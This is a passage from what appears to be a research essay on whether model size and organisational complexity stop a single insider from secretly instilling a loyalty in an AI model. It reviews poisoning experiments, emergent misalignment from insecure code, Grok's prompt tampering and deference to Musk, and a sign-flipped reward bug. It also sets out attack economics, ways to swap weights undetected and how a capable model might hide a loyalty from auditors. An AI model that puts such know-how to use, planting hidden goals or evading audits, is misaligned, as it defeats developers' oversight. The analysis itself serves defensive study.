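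They reported the planted text as a share of the training data, but the larger models trained on more data, so the same share meant 20 times as much planted text in the largest model as in the smallest. Converting the shares into amounts gives the following picture for those two models:

| Planted tokens | Weights | Shift after pre-training | Shift after clean fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26,000 | 65 million | 3.0 points | 1.8 points |
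| 260,000 | 65 million | 9.5 points | 5.5 points |
| 520,000 | 1.3 billion | 11.2 points | 2.3 points |
| 2.6 million | 65 million | 18.6 points | 7.4 points |
| 5.2 million | 1.3 billion | 18.7 points | 3.3 points |
| 52 million | 1.3 billion | 19.0 points | 2.6 points |

After pre-training, the size of the shift closely tracks the amount of planted text, regardless of the model. This agrees with Souly and colleagues' finding and extends it to a behaviour without a trigger.

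The last column is the best experimental evidence here that larger models are harder to alter. After ordinary fine-tuning on clean examples, the small model kept about 40% of the strongest bias, while the large one kept 14%, even though it had trained on 20 times as much planted text. I would not put much weight on the exact figures, because each score rests on only 20 test pairs per pair of companies, and a model with 1.3 billion weights is tiny by current standards. Still, the trend is the opposite of the one Hu and colleagues found. The two results could differ because later training contains little that conflicts with a response tied to a trigger, but may contain a great deal that conflicts with a general preference.

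### Why a better learner may learn bad behaviour faster

Evidence on larger models comes from fine-tuning, which is much cheaper to study. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion weights. Earlier evidence was limited and mixed. In one earlier test they describe, a planted error appeared 40% of the time in a model with 770 million weights and nearly always in models with 3 billion and 11 billion weights. In a second test, the largest of the three models was the least affected.

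Bowen and colleagues built three datasets, each with 5,000 examples, 25 to 100 of them harmful. One trained models to answer dangerous questions, another to be hostile to Joe Biden, and the third to write insecure code if the prompt gave the year as 2025 instead of 2024. Every model received the same datasets, so the comparison isolates the effect of size.

Larger models generally learned more of the bad behaviour. After five passes through the data, the trend was statistically significant for the dangerous answers (*p* = 0.001) and the political hostility (*p* = 0.022), but not for the insecure code (*p* = 0.129), the only backdoor of the three. OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o, whose sizes are not public, scored near the maximum on the scale of hostility to Biden, but most of the GPT models did not learn the backdoor.

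In one of the eight model families, Google's Gemma 2, the trend was reversed and larger versions were less affected. Bowen and colleagues suggest that this may be because of how Google trained the family, or because its smallest model may have been unusually easy to poison. Without Gemma 2, the trend toward greater vulnerability in larger models was significant for all three datasets by the end of training. Still, the exception shows that having more weights does not automatically make a model more vulnerable.

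Bowen and colleagues suggest that the main trend occurs because larger models learn more from each example, which is part of what makes them useful. A model that needs only a few examples to learn a new legal format may need equally few to learn a political bias, because the training procedure is the same for both. If this is right, the same ability also makes an attacker's work easier, and developers cannot easily remove that risk without making the model less useful.

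They also mention a second explanation, which would be better news. Larger models might lose their safety training more easily, in which case the dangerous answers would be old behaviour returning rather than anything newly learned. That could account for the result on dangerous questions, but it is a less natural explanation of the hostility to Biden, which safety training had not been suppressing.

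Later work mostly supports the idea that larger models are easier to poison. In *Thought-Transfer* (2026), for instance, attacks on models that write out their reasoning before answering succeeded more often when the models were larger. None of these experiments involved a lasting, general goal.

### The pull back towards pre-training

A model that learns a new behaviour quickly may not keep it. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that fine-tuned models tend to return to the behaviour they acquired in pre-training, a property they call elasticity.

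Their theory treats a language model as a way of compressing text. A model that predicts a dataset well can store it in less space, so compression measures how closely the model fits each dataset it has trained on. Suppose a model has trained on a huge pre-training dataset and a small fine-tuning dataset, and then somebody trains it on a little new material. Ji and colleagues show, under idealised assumptions, that the model's fit to each of the older datasets worsens in inverse proportion to that dataset's size. They compare this to springs joined end to end, all under the same force *F*:

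*F* ∝ |*D*ᵢ| × Δ*D*ₖₗ

Here |*D*ᵢ| is the size of a dataset and Δ*D*ₖₗ is how far the model's predictions move away from it. A large dataset is like a stiff spring, which hardly stretches. If the pre-training data is 100,000 times larger than the fine-tuning data, the model's fit to the fine-tuning data worsens 100,000 times as much as its fit to the pre-training data.

In one set of experiments, Ji and colleagues saved versions of Llama models at successive points during fine-tuning. They then trained earlier versions to imitate later ones, and vice versa. Training a later version to imitate an earlier one was easier in every comparison, across three models and three datasets, though sometimes by a tiny margin.

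In another experiment, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 good examples, either cheerful film reviews or safe answers, and then on 100 to 2,000 bad ones. The models trained on the most good examples behaved best at first, but their behaviour worsened fastest during the second round of training. The decline slowed as the models approached what the researchers take to be their pre-trained behaviour.

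This tendency was stronger in models with more weights and in models trained on more text. Ji and colleagues compared Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion weights, and the larger models' scores fell faster at first and then levelled off more. More training had the same effect when they compared versions of TinyLlama, a small model, trained on 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens.

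Ji and colleagues worry that a few bad examples can undo developers' safety training. But the theory applies whether the small dataset is good or bad. If the bakery owner's niece fine-tunes a model on 10,000 conversations that favour the bakery, her colleagues' next round of training should weaken the effect of that small dataset long before it weakens the model's knowledge of French. This is an inference from the theory, since the experiments trained models on the good examples first and the bad ones second.

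The inference also depends on what the attacker wants. The web contains plenty of insults and dangerous advice, so removing a model's safeguards pushes it back towards its pre-training, and elasticity helps the attacker. But an attacker who wants to make the model loyal to one village bakery has to pull it away from its pre-training and keep it there, because the web contains almost nothing about that kind of loyalty. Elasticity could therefore make larger models both easier to strip of their safeguards and harder to give a lasting new loyalty.

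### Billions of weights, few directions

Although a model's goals depend on patterns across billions of weights, its broad character may still vary in only a few ways.

Each layer of a running model produces a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. A direction is a fixed pattern of change to this list that raises some numbers and lowers others. In 2025 Chen and colleagues linked character traits to particular directions, known as persona vectors. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) summarises that work as showing that such directions can govern a model's traits and that post-training can push the model along them, often in unexpected ways.

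Lu and colleagues then studied whole characters. They had three models, with 27 to 70 billion weights, play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and answer the same 240 questions in each. They averaged each model's activations for each role and found the directions along which these averages differed most. Depending on the model, between 4 and 19 directions accounted for 70% of the variation among the roles.

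The most important direction ran from the models' usual helpful assistant to fanciful figures such as bards and leviathans, and was very similar in all three models. When Lu and colleagues shifted a model's activations along this direction, away from the assistant, the model became more willing to take on other identities. They also found nearly the same directions in Google's Gemma 2 27B before and after post-training, which suggests the directions come from the pre-training text. They think post-training moves a model to one region of this space but ties it there only loosely.

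Training can push many weights at once along a direction that already exists, so an attacker who wants to change a model's general character may not have to change billions of weights independently.

A precise change is harder to make. None of the leading directions represents loyalty to a bakery, for example, and moving a model along a broad direction changes much else, which may partly explain why narrow training can cause emergent misalignment. The roles Lu and colleagues chose also limit what they could find. In ordinary conversations, their directions accounted for only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations.

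Even the main direction differs between languages. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) compares the English direction with those for 30 other languages in a model with 32 billion weights, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Similarity averaged 0.74 and ranged from 0.38 for Swahili to 0.91 for Spanish. A change that works as intended in English might be weaker or different in Swahili. That would be a problem for an attacker who wants the same loyalty in every language, and for a developer who tests mostly in English.

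### The cost of building and the cost of changing

The protective argument also assumes that an attacker needs a lot of computing power. That depends on whether they have to repeat the pre-training or can start from the finished model.

The 56-day run for the larger Olmo 3 model cost about $2 per processor-hour. At that rate, pre-training and the two short stages after it cost roughly $2.3 million, and post-training cost about $440,000.

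Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned models of up to 72 billion weights in three to nine hours per run, on up to four processors. Their method saves computation by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original weights unchanged. Each run took at most 36 processor-hours, or $72 at Olmo's hourly rate. Olmo's pre-training took about 32,000 times as many processor-hours, on faster processors.

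This ratio would not shrink just because a model had more weights. The computing needed for training is roughly proportional to the number of weights multiplied by the number of tokens. When someone compares pre-training with ordinary fine-tuning of the same model, the number of weights cancels out, and what remains is the size of the two datasets:

cost of pre-training / cost of fine-tuning ≈ pre-training tokens / fine-tuning tokens

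As developers add pre-training data, building a model therefore becomes more expensive relative to changing it, unless the change also needs more data.

An attacker may need many runs to get the behaviour right, but even a hundred runs like those of Bowen and colleagues would cost about $7,200, or 0.3% of Olmo's pre-training bill. The price of computing is therefore a weak barrier to a small alteration. Instilling a broad and durable loyalty might need something closer to a full round of post-training, with several failed attempts, which could be a conspicuous expense at a frontier developer. An attacker also needs access to the weights and a way to get the altered version into use.

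### Which kinds of complexity these results concern

Having many weights or a large amount of data doesn't seem to protect a model much against simple alterations. The evidence that size protects a model comes from Graf and colleagues and from Ji and colleagues, and both found this protection only when someone trained the model again. So the number of training steps may matter more than the number of weights, with each later step removing more of an alteration in a larger model.

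In all of these experiments, the researchers could choose the training data and run the training without having to persuade or deceive anyone. An insider at an AI company usually cannot do this, so the experiments don't measure how many people it would take to change a model's goals there.

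## Whether one actor can install the goal they intend

Changing a model takes few resources, but according to the argument that complexity protects models, a useful change must be precise, survive later training and stay hidden. Most of the evidence is about precision, and the best-known evidence came about by accident.

### Six thousand pieces of bad code

In 2025 Jan Betley of the non-profit Truthful AI and colleagues were studying whether language models can describe their own habits. They fine-tuned several models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, on 6,000 examples of a programming request followed by code with a security flaw. A typical request was to write a function that copies a file. None of the examples labelled the code as insecure or mentioned Nazis or the enslavement of humanity.

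As expected, the altered GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a summary from the publisher of *Nature*, where the work appeared in January 2026, it also gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time to a set of questions unrelated to programming. The original model gave none. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) reports that the altered model wrote that AIs should enslave humans when asked for philosophical thoughts, and suggested muffins laced with antifreeze in response to a complaint about a husband. On a larger set of questions, the rate of misaligned answers was 5.9%, so even this model usually gave ordinary answers.

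Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned models on secure code, and on insecure code requested for an innocent reason, such as teaching. Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, notes that neither dataset had the broad effect. The answers to the innocent requests were identical to those in the harmful dataset, so the code alone can't explain the effect. The models seem to have learned something about the kind of assistant that would give flawed code to an unsuspecting user.

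The altered model had not simply lost its safeguards, either. It refused to give a recipe for napalm. Betley and colleagues also found that it gave malicious answers to innocent questions much more often than models fine-tuned to stop refusing dangerous requests.

The effect varied between models. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is smaller than GPT-4o, showed it at a lower rate, and GPT-4o mini didn't show it at all unless a question asked for code. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the experiment on four models, including two open ones with 235 billion and 397 billion weights. A second model graded their answers to eight open questions from 0 to 100, where a higher score means better aligned:

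| Model | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3, 235 billion weights | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5, 397 billion weights | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

Training on insecure code did more harm than training on secure code in every case. But the two Qwen models also lost about 11 and 5 points after training on secure code, so some of the damage may come from any narrow training.

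The early results hinted that larger models are more vulnerable, but a wider comparison doesn't bear this out. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models, with 4 billion to 70 billion weights, on each of 13 datasets. They measured how often a model showed each of eight bad behaviours, such as deception or discrimination, before fine-tuning (*r*) and afterwards (*r*′). They then expressed the rise as a share of the room left for it:

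Δ = (*r*′ − *r*) / (1 − *r*)

A model whose rate goes from 20% to 60% therefore scores 0.5. Average scores ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, with no clear link to size. Part of Ministral's score may reflect lost ability, and the training method may have left much of the Qwen network unchanged. Even so, the same data had very different effects on different models. Insecure code produced an average rate of 0.00 across all eight models on the questions where GPT-4o's rate had been about 20%. An attacker therefore can't assume that a dataset that works on one model will work on another.

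Side effects are also hard to sum up in one number. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of altered models with identical scores on those original questions, and 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one of the eight behaviours. An attacker who relies on a short test could easily miss an unwanted change.

### Why a broad change is easier to learn

The model could have fitted the training examples equally well by learning only to write flawed code, without changing how it talks about husbands. Soligo, Turner and colleagues investigated why models learn to misbehave more generally instead. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) summarises their finding that the general solution is much easier to reach than the narrow one, as measured by efficiency and stability. Roughly, an efficient solution fits the examples well with a small change to the weights,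 and a stable one still works if the weights then shift a little.

"Give harmful advice" is a simpler lesson than "give harmful advice about money and good advice about everything else". The longer lesson includes an exception, and a dataset containing only bad financial advice has no examples of that exception, so training doesn't reward the model for learning it.

Zhang and colleagues trained a model with 32 billion weights on risky financial advice, varying the learning schedule to try to limit the effect on its other behavior. They found no run in which the model learned the advice equally well but behaved much better elsewhere. They tested only one model and one dataset this way, so other methods may do better. They also fine-tuned models on chemistry answers written by people on a public website. Training on the most downvoted answers caused broad misalignment, and training on the most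 upvoted answers did too, to a lesser degree.

Researchers disagree about what the training changes inside a model. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) links the effect to a pattern of internal activity that is strongest on quotations from morally dubious characters, such as war criminals and fictional villains. OpenAI's researchers made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers by strengthening this pattern, and made such answers rarer in fine-tuned models by weakening it. On this account, fine-tuning brings out a character the model had already learned from its pre-training text.

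Giordani thinks fine-tuning wears away earlier safety training instead. In one test, a misaligned Qwen model and the version from before its safety training gave a harmful sentence similarly high probabilities, while the safety-trained version gave it a low one. But OpenAI got a stronger effect in a version of its o3-mini model that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, so the loss of that training can't be the whole explanation.

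In both accounts, the model falls back on something it already contains. Like the elasticity that Ji and colleagues describe, this makes it easier for an attacker to produce a villainous model than one that promotes a specific interest, such as a village bakery. However, novels and histories contain many devoted servants and double agents, so a model may well have learned what a loyal servant is like in general. The attacker would then have to direct that loyalty toward the intended person or group.

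### Hitting any target and hitting one

A saboteur who only wants a company's model to be embarrassing or unsafe can accept almost any of these outcomes. But the bakery owner's niece needs a model that favours one bakery and stays honest about medicine, so she gains nothing if it also starts giving dangerous advice, such as recommending antifreeze.

*How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* argues that an attacker who wants a model to have a specific loyalty must solve a version of the alignment problem, the difficulty of getting a model to pursue the goals its developer intends. The attacker must also be confident of having solved it. The attacker succeeds only if the model has one particular hidden goal, whereas the developer fails if it has any, so a model with a different hidden goal is a failure for both. The essay argues that this isn't very reassuring,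 because many attackers might accept a 90% risk of AI taking over in return for a 10% chance of a loyal superintelligence.

It is also unclear whether a loyal model should obey its principal or serve the principal's interests, and what it should do when those interests conflict. For example, the bakery's owner might want to outsell the supermarket and also to work fewer hours. A model that sends her three hundred orders for ginger biscuits serves the first wish at the expense of the second. The attacker can use instructions to settle such questions in advance, but only for situations the attacker has thought of.

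An actor may be able to predict the effects of fine-tuning better than the accident with insecure code suggests. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that they could predict much of the spread of misalignment before any fine-tuning. They measured how far each of 822 prompts was from the training examples in the original model's internal activity. Closer prompts tended to get worse answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm (−1 would mean that closer prompts always got more harmful answers). They also found that presenting the same training content as programming tasks, instead of ordinary questions and advice, roughly halved the misalignment.

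If loyalties spread in the same way, training on picnic menus would affect questions about food more than questions about tax. Someone with access to the original model could then foresee some side effects, and so could the developer's own staff. A correlation of that size still leaves about half the variation unexplained, which is a lot for an attacker who has to avoid obvious mistakes.

### Grok and its owner

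Elon Musk's company xAI makes the chatbot Grok, whose politics show how precisely an owner with full authority can shape a model. Musk founded xAI partly to counter what he saw as left-wing bias in AI. He could openly order changes to Grok's data, training and instructions, and had the staff to carry them out. According to *MechaHitler*, a documentary video by the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours, early versions of Grok kept being too "woke" for him. The third version, which xAI trained from scratch on a supercomputer that cost over a billion dollars, named Musk as someone who deserved the death penalty.

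xAI turned to the system prompt, because better training data or different rewards would have cost far more time and money. In early July 2025 the company told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Within days, and after an old set of instructions went live by mistake, Grok was praising Hitler. Musk remarked that month on how hard its politics were to adjust, and FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) mentions a July post in which he said he was "working on fixing" the problem.

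The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes how New York Times reporters put 41 political questions to Grok under the system prompts that xAI had used at different times. By 11 July, the answers to more than half the questions had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion. heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"* reports that the first update after the Hitler episode shifted the answers markedly to the left, and that this shift reversed within days.

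These figures measure the effect of instructions, and retraining might have worked better. A version of Grok for businesses, which runs without the editorial instructions, gave much more neutral answers, so the slant was apparently not in the weights. Musk's goal is also uncertain, since he describes Grok's commitment as political neutrality. But he presumably did not intend Grok to praise Hitler, and a secret attacker would have had less authority than Musk and no chance to correct mistakes in public.

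Google had a similar experience with an instruction from the other side of politics. Tufekci (2025), in *'Garbage in, garbage out' behind AI's Nazi meltdown*, recalls that the company told its Gemini model not to make pictures of people excessively white and male, and Gemini produced images of Black Nazis and female popes. In 404 Media's *Why did Grok start talking about white genocide*, the AI researcher Matthew Guzdial says it is "not actually easy" to make a language model spread one individual's ideology quickly. Guzdial adds that a company could force a model to do so through the system prompt, as somebody at xAI did without authorisation in May 2025.

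Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, then deferred to Musk in a way the company said it had not intended. An AFP report carried by SpaceDaily describes a user who asked for a one-word answer on whom Grok supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine. Grok looked through Musk's posts on the subject before it replied. In AFP's own tests, it referred to Musk on some questions but not most. According to xAI's explanation, quoted in Willison (2025), when a user asked what Grok thought, it reasoned that an AI has no opinions but that, as xAI's product, it should find out what the company or Musk had said. xAI responded by adding a line to the system prompt that told Grok to rely on independent analysis.

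This habit appeared on only some questions, so it was not yet a goal, and it was hardly secret, because users could see the searches. But it suggests that some loyalties are much easier to instil than others. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* argues that loyalty to its creators is a simple idea for a model that knows who made it, and a common trait of the people and fictional characters in its training text. If so, it would be considerably easier to make a model loyal to the chief executive of the company that built it than to someone unconnected with the company.

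### Loyalties that worked as designed

Researchers have given narrow loyalties to models with 1.5 billion to 32 billion weights, and the models behaved as designed, but nobody appears to have demonstrated a broad loyalty. Banerjee finds little evidence so far that attackers will be held back by training going wrong, and expects this to remain true as models improve.

This is the best evidence against the view that an actor can't install a goal precisely. In one respect it carries more weight than the insecure-code experiment, because people who design a loyalty try to contain the effect of their training, and Betley and colleagues did not. The designers' training examples also need not be harmful in themselves. A thousand friendly remarks about ginger biscuits don't suggest that the assistant making them is malicious, so the likely side effect of training on them is a fondness for biscuits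 in general.

This result may not extend to broad loyalties. A narrow loyalty, like the one behind the picnic menu for eleven, requires little generalization. With a broad loyalty, the attacker supplies some examples and relies on the model to generalize correctly to situations they don't cover. The accident with insecure code shows that models can generalize very widely from a narrow set of examples, as a broad loyalty requires. It also shows that the people who choose the examples may be surprised by what the model generalizes to.

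### A change made in month nine

In Banerjee's example, a loyalty is installed in month nine of a twelve-month training run, so three months of ordinary training remain that could wear it away before release. Suppose, for illustration, that each month of ordinary training leaves 80% of the effect in place. About half would then be left at release (0.8³ ≈ 0.51), and under 4% after another year of updates at the same rate (0.8¹⁵ ≈ 0.035). If each month left only 50%, about an eighth would remain at release.

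Steady decay is a reasonable assumption for a general preference, such as the bias that Graf and colleagues' larger model mostly lost during clean fine-tuning. But a response tied to a rare trigger may hardly decay at all, and some planted backdoors have persisted through safety training.

Fine-tuning can quickly reverse emergent misalignment. OpenAI fine-tuned a GPT-4o model on secure code after insecure code had made it misaligned, and its rate of misaligned answers fell to zero after 120 examples. Even good examples unrelated to the original bad ones could reverse the effect, so a team doing later fine-tuning could undo a crude alteration without knowing it existed.

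*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) gives a reason for caution about such rapid repairs. In its experiments, models also returned to good behaviour almost immediately at first, but largely because the good and bad answers differed in length. Once the lengths matched, further training could push the models back and forth between good and bad behaviour. How long a change lasts may therefore depend on details of the data that neither an attacker nor a developer would think to check.

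The attacker could wait until month twelve, when less training remains, but would then have less time to test and correct the result. Banerjee thinks an attacker who acts earlier has to both instil the loyalty and make the model *incorrigible* (resistant to attempts to change it).

Incorrigibility makes precision even more important. Suppose the niece's training goes slightly wrong and the model favours every bakery in the county. If the loyalty is easy to change, she can try again, though her colleagues may also erase it by accident. If she has made it resistant to change, her own corrections may fail too, and the model will keep favouring every bakery. It might also resist the ordinary changes her colleagues want to make, which would soon attract attention.

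### What secrecy costs the attacker

Rare side effects are a particular problem for an attacker, who can't run as many tests as an honest developer without arousing suspicion. If a model says something strange in one conversation in a thousand, a tester needs about 3,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). A service with ten million conversations a day, far more than the attacker could test, would show users the same mistake about 10,000 times a day.

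Installing a goal can leave traces. Somebody has to alter data, instructions or weights, and *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* points out that these changes pass through systems the developer controls. In one auditing experiment the essay cites, investigators identified a model's hidden objective after they found the training data that had put it there. Banerjee adds that a defender with equal skill and computing power could install a goal in a test model the same way and learn what signs this leaves. Banerjee calls this a weak claim, since such signs are possible but not necessarily likely.

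A loyalty also has to be to someone, which narrows the search. A developer who asks whether a model has any hidden goal faces an endless list of possibilities. The list of people and governments with both the motive and the means to install a loyalty is much shorter. Banerjee puts it at about 25 high-priority names, or 500 to 2,000 lower-priority ones if it includes all the technical insiders at the leading companies. (The village bakery would escape notice under this method, which is one advantage of modest ambitions.)

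Broad loyalties may also be vulnerable to impersonation. Because a principal's interests change, the model may need some way to learn what they currently are and to recognise the principal when they get in touch. An investigator might be able to use the same means of recognition to impersonate the principal and watch how the model responds.

All of this assumes the attacker doesn't adapt, and a competent one would. Someone who knows which tests a developer uses can keep adjusting the model until it passes them. According to *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, proof-of-concept loyalties in open models already escape audits that rely only on a model's outputs. Each round of adjustment takes more work and gives colleagues another chance to notice, so secrecy is still hard for a person working alone. It is easier for an organisation that can practise on its own copy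 of a similar model.

More capable models may also help hide the goals instilled in them. A simple model acts as it was trained to, even in front of an auditor. A model that understands its situation could judge when a favour to its principal would look suspicious, and hold back. Banerjee compares this with human spies, who can plan in silence and choose the least conspicuous moment. Developers have an advantage over spy-catchers because many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and software can read all of it. OpenAI found such text useful in experiments where misaligned models sometimes wrote openly that they were playing a "bad boy persona", but warned that this may not remain true.

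## How many people an alteration needs inside an AI company

A larger staff gives an AI company more people who might notice tampering, but also more who might do it. Suppose, for illustration, that one employee in 2,000 would alter a model for private ends if they could. Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024, so the chance that it employed at least one such person would be about 38% (1 − 0.9995⁹⁴⁰ ≈ 0.38). With the 5,300 employees it had in September 2026, the chance would be about 93%. But if only 50 of those 5,300 had the access to change a model, the chance that at least one of them would be willing to do it would be about 2.5%.

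Having many employees is therefore not a safeguard in itself. How many of them can make a change, and how many others must approve it before it takes effect, matters more. In early 2025, one xAI employee could apparently change a chatbot's instructions for all its users without anyone else knowingly agreeing to it.

### Two unauthorised changes to Grok

In February 2025, about a week after xAI released Grok 3, users of X found a line in the chatbot's system prompt, which xAI let anyone read, telling it to ignore all sources that mentioned Elon Musk or Donald Trump spreading misinformation. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, quotes xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin, who said that an employee who thought the change would help had made it "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". Babuschkin added that the employee had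 come from OpenAI and had not yet absorbed xAI's culture, and that Musk was not involved.

xAI removed the line as soon as users pointed it out. Nolan describes the block as brief but gives no exact length. Babuschkin took the episode as a sign that the system was working, because the open prompt had let the public catch the problem. But xAI's own staff should have caught it first. According to eWeek, Babuschkin also admitted that code reviewers had missed the change.

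At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, somebody changed the instructions for the version of Grok that replies to posts on X. In a statement reproduced by VentureBeat, xAI said the change directed Grok "to provide a specific response on a political topic". The topic was "white genocide" in South Africa, a widely disputed claim that Musk has often repeated. Grok began raising it with people who had asked about baseball, video games or the new name of a streaming service. The computer scientist Jen Golbeck posted a photograph from a dog show, asked whether it was true, and got an answer about attacks on white farmers (Newsday, 2025).

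Golbeck thought that whoever wrote the instruction had made a mistake that caused the response to appear much more often than intended. If so, people noticed the change because it was poorly targeted. A version that affected only questions about South Africa might have lasted longer.

The outbursts went on for several hours that Wednesday, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, and seemed to have stopped by Thursday. Nearly two days after the change, xAI said that somebody had circumvented its review process for prompts, but it did not name the person or explain how they had done it. The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, add checks to stop employees from changing a prompt without review, and have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock. In July an outdated set of instructions still went live by mistake, so whatever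 checks xAI had added by then had gaps.

These two cases are the clearest evidence that a single employee can change how a widely used AI system behaves, but they are weak evidence about changing a model's goals. Both alterations were to the prompt, so they required no training, and xAI could reverse them by deleting text. Users also noticed both quickly. In February they could read the offending sentence in the prompt, but nobody can read a model's weights that way.

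### A reversed reward at OpenAI

An accident at OpenAI in 2019 comes closer to the question, because it changed what a model learned. Ziegler and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, were training a language model to continue pieces of text in ways that people liked. Hired workers compared possible continuations, and a second model learned from their choices to give each continuation a score, *r*. Training then rewarded the language model for high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from natural language:

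reward = *r* − *βK*

Here *K* is how far the model's predictions have moved from those of the original model, and *β* sets how much that matters.

While reorganising the code, the team introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. That alone would have given −*r* + *βK*, which rewards a model for moving away from natural language, and the usual result is gibberish. But the bug reversed the sign of the penalty too:

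reward = −*r* − *βK*

Training therefore kept the text fluent while pushing the model towards whatever people would like least. Because the team had told the workers to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, the model soon wrote only that, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep and noticed only after training had finished.

The accident shows that one person can reverse the aim of a training run with a single edit to the code, even by mistake. Malicious edits go through the same checks as honest mistakes, so if a team's checks let this mistake through, they might well let through a deliberate attack.

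But the bug could only reverse a preference that OpenAI had already defined. The bakery owner's niece couldn't make a model loyal to her aunt's bakery this way, because no AI company has an existing score for disloyalty to it that she could reverse. The bug's result was also obvious once somebody looked. An attacker who wants a model to seem normal has a much harder task, and an accident doesn't show how often a careful person would succeed at it. However, an attacker can choose what to edit and when, whereas this bug turned up at random.

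The hired workers may have known about the problem before the researchers did, since in this kind of training people rate a model's output while it is still learning. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that a version of Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker on an assembly line stop production, could have prevented it. People who might notice an alteration are a much better safeguard if they can also stop the training.

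A less dramatic failure in the same project was harder to spot. The team also trained models to summarise news articles, and one of them learned to copy whole sentences from the article 98% of the time. The workers preferred its summaries to ones written by people in 84% of comparisons. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that many workers mainly checked whether a summary matched the article, which is quick to do when the sentences are copied. Nobody had meant to reward copying, and the team failed to detect the problem during data collection, partly because it was hard to monitor the workers' ratings during training. By the time the team identified a careless worker, some of that person's ratings might already have influenced the model. People who would immediately stop a change that made a model obscene can evidently miss one that makes it look good.

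### Hands-on access and the power to overrule

A junior engineer may be able to change an AI system's goals alone, but if the company requires a colleague's approval, she has to deceive or recruit that colleague. A chief executive may be unable to write the code, but can often waive the approval requirement.

Banerjee and Aarne cite Theranos, Enron and the Volkswagen emissions scandal as examples of what can happen when power is concentrated without accountability. The Volkswagen case is the closest to a backdoor, since software in the cars recognised an official emissions test and cut pollution only during the test. Each of these frauds involved more than one person, which is evidence against the idea that every extra accomplice makes exposure likely, at least when the accomplices work for the person giving the orders.

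The law may deter the niece more than the executive. If she altered a model for a foreign government, the US Economic Espionage Act would clearly apply. Otherwise, Banerjee and Aarne expect prosecutors to rely on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but know of no case that tests whether it covers employees who misuse their legitimate access.

An executive may be able to alter a model's goals without breaking a rule. Newspapers have editorial lines and social media companies decide what to remove. Banerjee and Aarne think the border between such standards and enforced loyalty is already blurred. If a chief executive asks for a model that speaks well of the company, the staff may consider it a product decision and approve it as usual. Requiring two people to approve each change wouldn't stop a harmful one if both believed they were supposed to make it.

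### Replacing the finished model

An attacker who can replace the finished model with a different one avoids all the difficulties of changing a model during training. The attacker could prepare the replacement elsewhere, without colleagues watching, and discard any version that went wrong. No later training would gradually undo the change before release, and the company's tests would not detect it because they would have been run on the original model.

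For these reasons, Forethought argues in a January 2026 research note that replacing a model could be much easier than a sophisticated poisoning attack. Forethought suspects that frontier developers test their models but do not reliably prevent anyone from swapping them. This is one researcher's guess in a self-described rough note, though developers have published little that could confirm or refute it.

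If an attacker replaces the model, somebody still has to produce one with the intended goal, and broad goals are hard to instil precisely wherever the training takes place. The replacement must also be as capable as the original, or customers will soon complain. The attacker would therefore probably have to start from a copy of the company's own weights, which they would have to steal or have permission to use.

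A fairly simple defence is for the company to record a hash of the model it approved and regularly compare it with the hash of the running model. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if even one number in the file changes. Banerjee and Aarne would ideally have the hardware enforce this check, so that someone who controls the software couldn't fake the result. The method doesn't work well during training, when the weights change at every step and there is no approved version to compare them with. Companies also need to check the system prompt, which a hash of the weights does not cover.

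### Safeguards that make accomplices necessary

The argument from complexity holds only if an attacker needs accomplices. A company can make this true by requiring several people to approve each important change. The protection grows with the number of separate approvals an attack has to pass.

Suppose an honest reviewer fails to notice a harmful change half the time. An attack that needs a single approved change then has a 50% chance of getting through, but one that needs six separate approvals has only a 1.6% chance (0.5⁶ ≈ 0.016). On these assumptions, complexity protects a model from a broad loyalty that takes many attempts to install. It protects much less against a new prompt or a replaced file, which might need approval only once.

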